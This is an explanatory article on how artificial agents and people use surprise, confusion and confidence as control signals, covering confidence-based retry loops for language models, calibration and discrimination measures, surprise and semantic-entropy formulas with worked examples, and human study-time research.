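# Surprise, confusion and certainty as control signals in artificial agents

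## Monitoring and control: the basic loop

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information and chooses what to do next, such as how to steer a robot, play a game or answer a question. Some agents also monitor their own work by estimating how unexpected an observation was, how much their candidate answers conflict, or how likely an answer is to be right. These estimates can serve as control signals that help determine how long the agent thinks, what it explores or remembers, and when it asks for help. Psychologists call the corresponding abilities in people metacognition, which Koriat (2015) describes as knowing about knowing.

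Much recent work on these signals concerns language models. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes one token at a time. Many current models write a reasoning trace, in which they work towards an answer, before they write the answer itself. Developers train many of these models further by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Agents that play games or control robots often learn this way too.

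*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin et al., 2026) builds a simple control loop around Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before working on a problem, the model gives a number between 0 and 1 for its chance of solving it. After answering, it gives a second number for the chance that its answer is right. A small classifier, fitted beforehand on 100 other problems, uses both numbers and either accepts the answer or triggers another attempt. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, its ratings and its reasons for those ratings, but not its earlier reasoning traces, which might lead it back to the same mistake. If there were several attempts, a final call to a model picks one of the answers.

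On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% with a single attempt to 56.9% with the loop. The loop averaged 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Extra attempts of any kind would have produced some of that gain. In a smaller test on 100 problems, accuracy was 44.0% with one attempt, 47.0% with the full loop, and 45.7% with a version that retried at random and averaged the same number of attempts. With so few problems, the difference between the last two could easily be chance. The full set supports the loop somewhat better, because making four attempts at every question and letting a model choose among them was both less accurate than the loop, at 53.7%, and more expensive, at $1.42 per question. But the two procedures also differ in what the model sees on a retry, so the comparison does not isolate the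 value of the confidence ratings.

### The object level and the meta level

The design follows a scheme that the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) developed for human memory in *Metamemory*. They divide a mind into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which has a model of the object level and can change what it does. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an action. The object level has no model of the meta level.

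In the Claude example, solving the problem happens at the object level. The two ratings are the monitoring, and the instruction to accept or retry is the control. The classifier is the control rule, which turns a monitoring signal into a decision. A simpler control rule would be a threshold, such as "retry whenever confidence is below 0.6".

Control by itself provides no information, so a system that only issues commands cannot find out whether they worked. Nelson and Narens describe the opposite case, monitoring without control, as a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but cannot change it. This description fits several language models fairly well.

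### Surprise, confusion and certainty

Surprise is a mismatch between what an agent predicted and what it observed, so it concerns the world, or at least the agent's picture of it. A programming agent that expects a test to pass and sees it fail has grounds for surprise. In response, it might attend to the failed test, store the episode in memory or make a new plan. A reinforcement learning agent might use surprise to steer exploration towards places it predicts badly.

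An agent is confused when the answers, actions or explanations it is considering conflict, or when none of them fits. If the programming agent finds three plausible causes for the failed test, each needing a different repair, it might think longer, run an experiment to tell the causes apart, or ask the user.

Certainty is high confidence in a particular answer or choice, where confidence is the agent's estimated probability that it is correct. Confidence is the natural signal for deciding when to stop. The agent can finish when its confidence is high, and check, retry or decline to answer when it is low.

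Surprise, confusion and certainty often occur together, but not always. A lottery winner is surprised but not confused, because everyone knows how lotteries work. Someone stuck on a mathematics problem may be confused although nothing unexpected has happened. An agent can also be certain of a wrong answer, with no surprise or confusion to signal the error. A controller that monitors only one of these signals will miss cases that another would have revealed.

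### What makes a signal useful for control

A signal can improve an agent's decisions only if it meets four conditions. It must track the quantity the decision depends on, and it must arrive before the decision. The agent must act on the signal, and the signal must keep tracking that quantity once the agent starts acting on it.

A judgement can be accurate about the wrong quantity. Nelson and Narens point out that a student who judges how well they know a fact right after studying it may be consulting short-term memory, while the exam will test long-term memory. For a language model deciding whether to retry, the useful quantity is how much another attempt would help. Low confidence is an imperfect proxy for this, because the model will also have low confidence on problems far too hard for it, where a retry is wasted. The proxy worked tolerably in Cao and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy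 rose from 16% to 42% on problems with low first ratings and fell from 67% to 64% on problems with high ones. The same ratings were of little use for choosing between attempts at one problem, because they varied widely between problems (a standard deviation of 0.27) but hardly at all between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.05). In the 100-problem test, taking the highest-rated of four attempts scored 44.0%, the same as a single attempt.

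When a rating is needed depends on the decision it informs. A rating that follows an answer comes too late to save the work of producing that answer, but it can still help decide whether to make a second attempt. Nelson and Narens report that people take less time to judge whether they will be able to recall a fact than to recall it, so they can use the judgement to decide whether to search memory at all. Claude's first rating could be used the same way, but Cao and colleagues' system always makes one attempt and uses the early rating only in the decision that follows.

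Models may have these signals without acting on them. Cao and colleagues asked nine language models for ratings without restricting their reasoning. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the length of the reasoning traces was not consistently related to the ratings. The models could tell hard problems from easy ones to some degree, but they did not reliably reason longer about the hard ones.

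*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on the link between monitoring and control. After each answer, the model could keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, the largest gap in the group. In another task, the model chose in advance whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that it monitors its answers without regulating its approach to the questions. The payoffs weaken this conclusion. Because a hint halves the credit, it is worth taking only when the chance of being right without it is below one half. Sonnet's score implies that it got only about six of the 72 questions wrong, so answering directly almost every time was close to the best policy. DeepSeek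 R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, showed a clearer failure of control. It withdrew more than 90% of its answers on tasks where all of them were correct.

The last condition, that a signal stays reliable when the controller acts on it, is easy to overlook because a signal can pass every test beforehand and still fail in use. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem, and each of its wrong answers has a 10% chance of being rated highly enough to be accepted. If the controller allows up to five attempts and stops at the first high rating, and the ratings are independent, the chance of accepting a wrong answer rises to 41%, because each retry is another opportunity for a mistake to be overrated. The chance would grow more slowly if ratings barely changed between attempts, as Claude's do. Training can also disturb a signal. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey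 *Metacognition in LLMs* that reinforcement learning from people's judgements of a model's answers can change the model's internal uncertainty, and therefore how that uncertainty relates to its behaviour.

### Who acts on the signal

In Cao and colleagues' system, the model supplies the ratings and a separate program acts on them. An outside program can also work without the model's own statements, either by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens or by using a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network but not that the network uses it, a limitation that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the causal gap. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction about a probe that improved a model's decisions about when to use external tools. They attribute the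 improvement to outside intervention, not to the model's own judgement.

Some evidence suggests that models have access to their own internal states. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had each of two models predict labels describing the strength of certain beliefs in its own activations, and then do the same for the other model. Both were better at predicting their own. When an activation pattern was inserted into a model without changing the text of the question, the model's reports shifted with it. A model reacting only to the wording would have given the same reports as before. These experiments tested only monitoring, and a model that can report a state may still not act on it.

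Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as metacognition. Liu and colleagues find no settled definition for language models and observe that many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Proust (2019), writing about animals and people, defends a functional definition, in which metacognition is a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity and need not involve a concept of oneself or of one's thoughts. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, start from a more demanding account, the usual one for humans, in which confidence rests on a separate reassessment of the representations that produced the answer. Language models may not make such a reassessment unless prompted to.

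Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, look for a distinct layer in agents built on language models, where a monitor follows the whole run and a controller intervenes when something goes wrong. They think loops that reflect on an answer and retry come close, but usually repair one answer and leave the rest of the run unregulated. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, call metacognition intrinsic when the agent itself decides how its learning should proceed, and extrinsic when its learning follows a fixed procedure designed by people. By that definition, Claude's retry loop is mostly extrinsic, because people chose the procedure and fitted the control rule.

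Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the agent. If the agent includes both the model and the program around it, the Claude system monitors and controls itself, but if the agent is the model alone, it monitors and something else controls. This distinction may make no practical difference on familiar tasks, but it matters when the tasks change, because a rule fitted to 100 problems doesn't change with them. Liu and van der Schaar similarly argue that a fixed learning procedure can stop working when the agent meets a new domain, or when its abilities outgrow the assumptions behind the design.

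### Calibration and discrimination

Wherever the control rule is located, it needs a signal whose faults are known. Nelson and Narens compare a person's report about their own mind to a telescope. An astronomer may just look through it, but a specialist in optics examines it to learn where it distorts. For confidence, the two main measurements are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, so that well-calibrated answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

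Suppose two models each answer ten questions, and each gets seven right and three wrong.

| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% each | 70% each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 98% each | 92% each | 1 | 0.29 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to recheck. Using it to pick three answers to check would find 0.9 errors on average, no better than picking at random. Model B is badly overconfident, yet checking its three least confident answers finds every error.

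The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Steyvers and Peters explain, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so Model A scores 0.5, the same as chance. Model B scores 1 because the right answer has higher confidence in all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For Model B, the gap is 0.02 for seven answers and 0.92 for three, so the error is 0.29. The result depends somewhat on the grouping. If all ten answers fall into one group, the error is 0.26.

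The control rule determines which measure matters more. Rechecking the least confident answers requires only discrimination, but weighing the cost of a check against the cost of an error also requires calibration. If a check costs $1 and an uncorrected error costs $5, an answer is worth checking whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 20%. With Model A, this rule checks all ten answers and spends $10, which is more than necessary but less than the $15 the errors would cost. With Model B, it checks nothing because the stated risk is only 8% even for the wrong answers, so all three errors go uncorrected.

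Model B's fault is easier to repair. Anyone with a set of marked answers can learn that 92% from this model means "probably wrong" and adjust the numbers or move the threshold. No such adjustment helps Model A, because it gives everything the same number. Real models fall between these extremes. Cao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 for the confidence of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, after answering, about the same as for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Gemini's expected calibration error was 0.53, against Claude's 0.11. When they fitted a classifier to Gemini's ratings from before and after each answer, the combined signal had an expected calibration error of 0.15.

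## How surprise, confusion and certainty are computed

An engineer can measure the calibration and discrimination of any confidence signal, however the agent computes it. But the methods differ greatly in how much compute they use, how much access to the agent they need, and which errors they miss. Surprise has several exact formulas, certainty has competing estimates that are each imperfect for known reasons, and confusion has no agreed formula.

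### Surprise

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning. The simplest is prediction error, the distance between what the agent observed (y) and what it predicted (ŷ):

prediction error = |y − ŷ|

Some agents use the squared distance instead. Either version needs only a single prediction, so a network that predicts the next camera image can compute it with little extra computation. In reinforcement learning, the prediction is often about reward. If an agent expected a value Q from its action, received a reward r, and reached a state with estimated value V, its error is |r + λV − Q|, where λ discounts the future. By this measure, an event is surprising only if it changes the agent's prospects of reward.

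Prediction error leaves out how sure the prediction was. If a forecast is 20°C and the thermometer shows 25°C, the error is 5 degrees whether the forecaster's standard deviation was 1 degree or 10. Surprisal takes this into account:

surprisal = −log₂ P(observation)

An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. If both forecasts are normally distributed, a reading within half a degree of 25°C has a surprisal of about 18 bits for the first forecaster and about 5 for the second.

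Some measures that look different rank observations in the same order. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that state prediction error, 1 − P(observation), always rises with surprisal, so a threshold on one can be converted into a threshold on the other. Squared error also rises with surprisal if the agent's predictions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread. In effect, an agent that relies on squared error treats all its predictions as equally certain.

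Surprisal also has a weakness, because an improbable event may teach the agent nothing. The usual example is a television showing static, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses as the "snow-screen paradox". If a screen has 100 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 100 bits however long the agent watches, even though the agent has nothing more to learn after the first moments.

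Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moved the agent's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior (the beliefs after the observation) from the prior (the beliefs before it):

Bayesian surprise = Σ posterior(h) × log₂ [posterior(h) / prior(h)]

The sum runs over all the hypotheses h that the agent considers, or becomes an integral if they form a continuum. If the agent's beliefs stay the same, every ratio is 1 and the result is zero. By this measure, static is surprising when it first appears but soon stops being so.

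A coin toss shows the difference in numbers. One agent knows nothing about the coin and spreads its belief evenly over every possible probability of heads, p, from 0 to 1, a distribution written as Beta(1,1). Another agent started with the same belief but has since seen 99 heads and 99 tails, so its belief is now Beta(100,100), which is tightly concentrated around one half. If the coin then lands heads, the surprisal is 1 bit for both agents, because both had given heads a probability of one half.

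Bayes' rule multiplies each agent's prior by p and divides it by one half, so the ratio of posterior to prior is 2p. Bayesian surprise is therefore the average of log₂(2p) under the posterior, or 1 plus the average of log₂ p. For the ignorant agent, whose posterior is Beta(2,1), the average of log₂ p is −0.72, so the surprise is 0.28 bits. For the experienced agent, the average is −0.996, so the surprise is 0.004 bits. The ignorant agent's estimate of the bias rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the experienced agent's rises from 0.500 to 0.502.

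| Measure | Unknown coin, Beta(1,1) | Well-tested coin, Beta(100,100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Surprisal | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.28 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Precision-weighted prediction error | 6 | 402 |

The last row uses a measure from *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, which divides the prediction error by the variance of the agent's belief about the bias. This is meant to give a violated expectation more weight when the agent held it confidently. The measure ranks the two tosses in the opposite order from Bayesian surprise because the experienced agent's belief has a much lower variance. It gives a misleading result here, since heads hardly violates a belief that the coin is fair. Two agents that both "respond to surprise" may therefore respond to quite different events.

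Bayesian surprise has two versions. Modirshanechi and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, averaging over the prior instead of the posterior. This gives 0.44 bits for the unknown coin instead of 0.28, so a threshold chosen for one version will not suit the other.

The main drawback of Bayesian surprise is that the agent needs a full distribution over hypotheses before and after each observation. Large neural networks do not normally keep one, so designers have to approximate it. Bayesian surprise also cannot show that the agent lacks the right hypothesis. If an agent considers two explanations equally likely, and each gives an observation a probability of one in a thousand, the surprisal is about 10 bits but the Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi count this as a strength, because the observation cannot help the agent choose between the explanations and would only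 waste its attention. But the Bayesian surprise is still zero if both explanations are wrong, even though the observation is a strong hint that they are.

In a world that changes, an agent may want to know whether an observation means its old beliefs no longer apply. Bayes Factor surprise, which Modirshanechi and colleagues also analyse, divides the probability of the observation under the agent's starting beliefs by its probability under the current ones. Suppose a machine has shown green so reliably that the agent now gives red a 5% chance, though it would give red 50% if it started afresh. A red light then has a surprise of 10. If the agent assumes the machine changes on one step in ten, Bayes' rule converts that surprise into a 53% chance that the machine has just changed, which is also the weight the agent should give to a belief rebuilt from scratch. After a green light, the chance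 and the weight are both about 6%.

### Certainty from the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, this probability can be used directly as a measure of confidence. The probability of a sentence, however, depends heavily on its length. Five tokens at 90% each give an answer probability of 59%, and twenty such tokens give 12%. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 90% for both answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this correction and found it helpful, but they note that it has little theoretical justification.

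Token entropy measures the spread of the next-token distribution:

token entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is the average surprisal of a token sampled from it. It can be computed while the model is still writing, so a controller can act on it before the answer is complete. However, it doesn't separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about wording. If four opening words each have probability 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits, even if all four lead to the same answer.

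Both signals require almost no computation beyond generating the text, if the model's operator reveals the probabilities. A related method, P(True), requires more. The model generates several possible answers, is given a list of them with its main answer, and judges whether the main answer is true. The confidence is the probability it assigns to the token for "true", not anything it writes. Farquhar and colleagues also put up to 20 labelled examples in the prompt to improve the judgement.

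### Agreement and semantic entropy

An agent can also answer the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This requires only the text of the answers, but each sample takes the computation of a full answer. The sampling must also be somewhat random, because a model that always picks its most probable token will usually agree with itself whether or not it knows the answer. For numbers or multiple-choice letters, the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. For sentences, the agent first has to decide which answers agree.

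Semantic entropy is a method for doing this. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and sorted them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model, GPT-3.5, judged the implications. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group, and if it matches none it starts a group of its own. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over groups:

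semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

Where the model's probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, and it performed about as well. Ten answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" might look like this:

| Answer | Times sampled | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
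| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |

The groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives 2.25 bits. If all five wordings had named Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.25 bits.

The method groups two answers together only if each implies the other, which can be too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1 October 1998" twice and "1998" once. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as unsure.

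Longer texts need more preparation because two sampled biographies of the same person may cover different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split a biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. For each question, they sampled three new answers and computed the entropy over these and the original claim. They then averaged the entropies across each claim's questions. The number of model calls grows quickly, so using the method as a running control signal takes a lot of compute.

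On open models from 2023, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than entropy over wordings did, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.69. P(True) scored 0.70 but improved with model size, so the ranking may not hold for current models. Sampling cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. If the model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers will agree and the semantic entropy will be zero. Semantic entropy can also be high when the model makes no error, because some questions have several right answers. If the question is to name a French river, the answers may include the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône, and the semantic entropy will be high even though all three are correct.

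### Probes and stated confidence

A probe estimates confidence from the network's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite earlier findings that confidence corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which would explain why such a simple classifier can work. Once trained, a probe takes almost no computation to run. But it needs access to the network's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and it may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues used as a comparison did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

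Verbalised confidence requires only a short reply and no access to the model beyond its text. Its meaning depends on when the model gives it. Before answering, the model can only estimate its average chance of being right across the answers it might give, but afterwards it can assess the answer it gave. In the Australian example, the ideal rating is 70% beforehand, and afterwards it is 100% if the model answered "Canberra" and 0% if it answered "Sydney". A rating given beforehand therefore cannot help to choose between two attempts at the same question.

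The confidence number a model states need not match its internal probabilities. Oh and Gobet cite a 2023 study in which measures based on token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The ratings in Cao and colleagues' retry loop show that the confidence newer models state also carries some information.

Using an ensemble takes more computation. Researchers train several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions differ. Sampling one language model ten times is not a substitute, because the ten answers come from the same learned weights and differ only because sampling is random.

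| Signal | Access it needs | Extra cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | Splits one meaning among many wordings |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the possible next tokens | Almost none | Counts a free choice of words as doubt |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | Several sampled answers and one more call | The model may believe its own error |
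| Agreement among samples | Text | One full answer per sample | Errors that recur in every sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text, ideally with token probabilities | About ten answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Recurring errors, and questions with several right answers |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained networks | Training and running each network | Errors that the networks share |
| Probe | Activations and marked answers | Training once, then almost none | Unfamiliar kinds of question |
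| Verbalised confidence before answering | Text | A short reply | Differences between attempts at one question |
| Verbalised confidence after answering | Text | A full answer and a short reply | Words that do not match the model's probabilities |

These signals apply to a single answer or step, but a long task has many steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all of them right is 36%. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of carrying uncertainty forward through a task. SAUP gives more weight to the steps that matter most in context, and UProp separates uncertainty that arises at the current step from uncertainty carried over from earlier steps.

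### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

When an agent is uncertain, its controller has to determine whether the uncertainty can be reduced. The usual distinction is between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data or thought, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink.

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty about the observation that remains under the updated beliefs. For the unknown coin, the toss's 1 bit of surprisal consists of 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise and 0.72 bits of remaining uncertainty. Tails would have given the same figures, so before the toss the agent can expect to learn 0.28 bits from it. Those 0.28 bits are the epistemic part of its uncertainty, and the other 0.72 are aleatoric.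 For the well-tested coin the parts are 0.004 and 0.996 bits, so the agent is just as unsure how the coin will land but can expect to learn almost nothing from tossing it.

An ensemble imitates this calculation with a handful of networks in place of a full distribution of beliefs:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric part = average entropy of the individual predictions

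epistemic part = total uncertainty − aleatoric part

Suppose two networks in an ensemble predict a coin flip. If both give heads a 50% chance, their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If one network gives heads 99% and the other 1%, the average prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each network's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.92 bits.

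This calculation depends on the networks disagreeing wherever they lack knowledge, and they often don't. Networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, which leaves the epistemic part close to zero when it should be large. Networks can also agree because they all hedge. Five networks with no data on a particular coin may all predict a 50% chance of heads, just as they would after training on many flips of a fair coin, and the formula will label all of that ignorance aleatoric.

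*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of uncertainty estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. None produced a pair of signals that each tracked only its own kind of uncertainty. A controller can therefore treat strong disagreement in an ensemble as fairly good evidence of missing knowledge, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is there.

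The distinction is also hard to draw because what counts as random depends on what the agent can observe. A coin toss is random to someone who sees only the result, but much less so to someone who can measure the coin's speed and spin. When a user asks a language model an ambiguous question, studying the text further won't settle what the user meant, but asking a clarifying question might. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so high semantic entropy may mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that the question has no single answer.

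### Confusion

Each existing measure of confusion captures part of it. The oldest line of work measures competition between responses. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) examines how people detect that a task needs more control, and defines conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. When the word "red" appears in green ink, reading the word activates the response "red" and seeing the ink activates the response "green".

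In a neural network model of such a task, incompatible responses are units that inhibit each other. Botvinick and colleagues measured the conflict between them with a quantity called Hopfield energy:

energy = −Σ aᵢ × aⱼ × wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. Inhibitory weights are negative, so the energy is positive when both units are active. With two units and a weight of −1, the energy is the product of the activations, which is zero if either unit is inactive. In simulations, energy was higher when a word and its ink color conflicted than when they matched. It also stayed high for longer when a model completed a word from its first two letters, where several words compete, than when it read the whole word.

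Energy does not always distinguish evenly matched activations from lopsided ones. With a weight of −1, activations of 0.3 and 0.3 give an energy of 0.09, and so do activations of 0.1 and 0.9. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had earlier proposed multiplying the entropy of the competing responses by their average activation, which separates the two pairs by giving 0.30 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Botvinick and colleagues preferred energy because Berlyne's measure needs further assumptions to convert activations into probabilities.

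Both measures reflect how strongly the responses are activated, which is lost when activations are converted to probabilities. Two responses with activations of 0.9 each are in much stronger conflict than two with activations of 0.05 each, but both pairs become 50% and 50%. A language model's token probabilities always add up to 1, so they show the relative support for each candidate but not how much support each one had before the conversion.

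Soar, a general problem-solving architecture that Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom described in 1987, treats confusion as an event instead of a quantity. It proposes operators (possible next actions) and applies rules that express preferences among them. Soar reaches an impasse when these preferences do not settle on one operator, or when it can do nothing with the one selected. In a tie, several operators remain and no rule favours any of them. In a conflict, one rule ranks operator A above B and another ranks B above A. In a no-change impasse, no operator is available or the chosen one cannot be carried out. Soar then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and it can store the solution as a new rule so that the same impasse does not recur.

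The type of impasse shows what is missing, so it can guide the agent's response better than a single number. In a tie, the agent needs a way to compare the options, and in a no-change impasse it needs a new option. The method takes little computation, but it requires explicit rules and preferences, which a language model does not have. It also detects only a failure to choose, so no impasse occurs when a bad rule leads the agent to clearly prefer the wrong operator.

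For language models, the nearest equivalent is conflict among sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. The pattern of the conflict matters as well as its amount. If five of ten samples are A and five are B, the agent has two rival answers and should look for a test that separates them. If five are A and the other five all differ, the other five look like guesses, and more information would probably help more than a test. The semantic entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 2.2 bits in the second, so a rule that equates higher entropy with stronger rivalry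 would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

The remaining sign is lack of progress. If an agent can measure its distance from the goal, such as the number of failing tests in a program, its progress over the last k steps is the distance k steps ago minus the current distance. An agent that has edited the code ten times and still has 12 failing tests is stuck, however confident it says it is. Oh and Gobet propose several reasons to abandon an approach, including repeated failure and effort beyond an acceptable limit, but have not tested them. However, many problems have no good measure of distance, and some solutions come all at once after a long stretch without visible improvement.

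Confusion differs from low confidence because it depends on how an agent's answers or explanations fit together, rather than on its confidence in any one answer. Someone calling the toss of a coin they know is fair has only 50% confidence in "heads" but is not confused, because nothing about the situation needs explaining. A person hearing Zeno's paradox for the first time is certain that Achilles will overtake the tortoise, but may still be confused by the argument that he cannot.

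An agent can be confused without being surprised. For example, a doctor knows that a patient has one of two diseases and thinks they are equally likely. The diseases need different drugs, but both cause a cough in 90% of cases. If the patient coughs, the surprisal is 0.15 bits, and the Bayesian surprise is zero because the cough doesn't change the probability of either disease. The doctor is still unsure which drug to give, but an agent that ordered another test only when surprised would not order one in this case.

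## What these signals control in people and animals

People use signals like these to decide how long to study, how carefully to respond, how far to revise a belief, and whether to attempt a task. Psychologists can measure the signal and the decision separately, and can sometimes change one while holding the other fixed. This lets them test how monitoring leads to control, including cases where it leads to a bad decision.

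### Study time

A student with an hour to learn a list of foreign words must decide how long to spend on each. The usual signal is a judgement of learning, the student's estimate of how likely they are to recall a word later. The view that long dominated the field is that people study each item until this judgement reaches a target, so the hardest items get the most time. *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2003) cites a review in which people gave the hardest items the most time in 35 of 46 experimental conditions.

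However, the extra time may be wasted. Nelson and Leonesio (1988) asked people to emphasize either speed or accuracy when studying. When aiming for accuracy, people spent up to 10 seconds more per item, mostly on the difficult ones, but they recalled hardly any more. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect".

Metcalfe and Kornell found the same effect with 12 students learning Spanish translations. Each screen showed an easy, a medium and a difficult word for between 5 seconds and a minute. With more time available, the students raised their average study time for a difficult word from 0.7 to 8.6 seconds, but recall of those words rose only from 1% to 4%. Recall of medium words rose from 7% to 23%. In a second experiment, the researchers set the times, giving 10 seconds to one level of difficulty and 1 second to each of the others. Total recall was 32% when the medium words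 got the 10 seconds, 27% when the easy words did and 25% when the difficult words did. This experiment also had only 12 students, and only the difference between the medium and difficult conditions was statistically reliable.

These results suggest that learners need to know how much more study would help, and that difficulty is a poor guide to this. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people use two rules that take this into account. They first drop the items they think they already know, then study the rest from easiest to hardest. They leave an item when their judgement of learning stops rising, whatever level it has reached. For example, a student whose judgement for a word goes from 20% to 35%, 45%, 47% and 47% over successive looks would then move on. If the student insisted on reaching 80% instead, they might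 never stop.

The first rule explains why earlier experiments seemed to show a preference for hard items. People in those experiments could choose among all the items, and skipping the ones they already knew would make their choices look hard on average. When Metcalfe and Kornell offered only words that people had just got wrong, the preference reversed. The words people chose to restudy had an average judgement of learning of 37, compared with 25 for the words they passed over.

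Metcalfe and Kornell had little evidence for the stopping rule when they proposed it. Later experiments found that, as the rule predicts, people spend little time on items they judge very easy or very hard and more on those in between. But this pattern also fits a simpler rule, in which people limit the time they will spend on any item.

Spending more time on hard items can help. Tullis and Benjamin (2011), in *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, let people pace their own study of a word list and tested whether they could later recognise the words. Self-pacing helped only the learners who gave the harder words more time. Recognising a word is easier than producing a Spanish translation, so even the hard words in this test were probably learnable. The best way to divide study time depends on how quickly learners improve on each item, which they cannot judge from difficulty alone.

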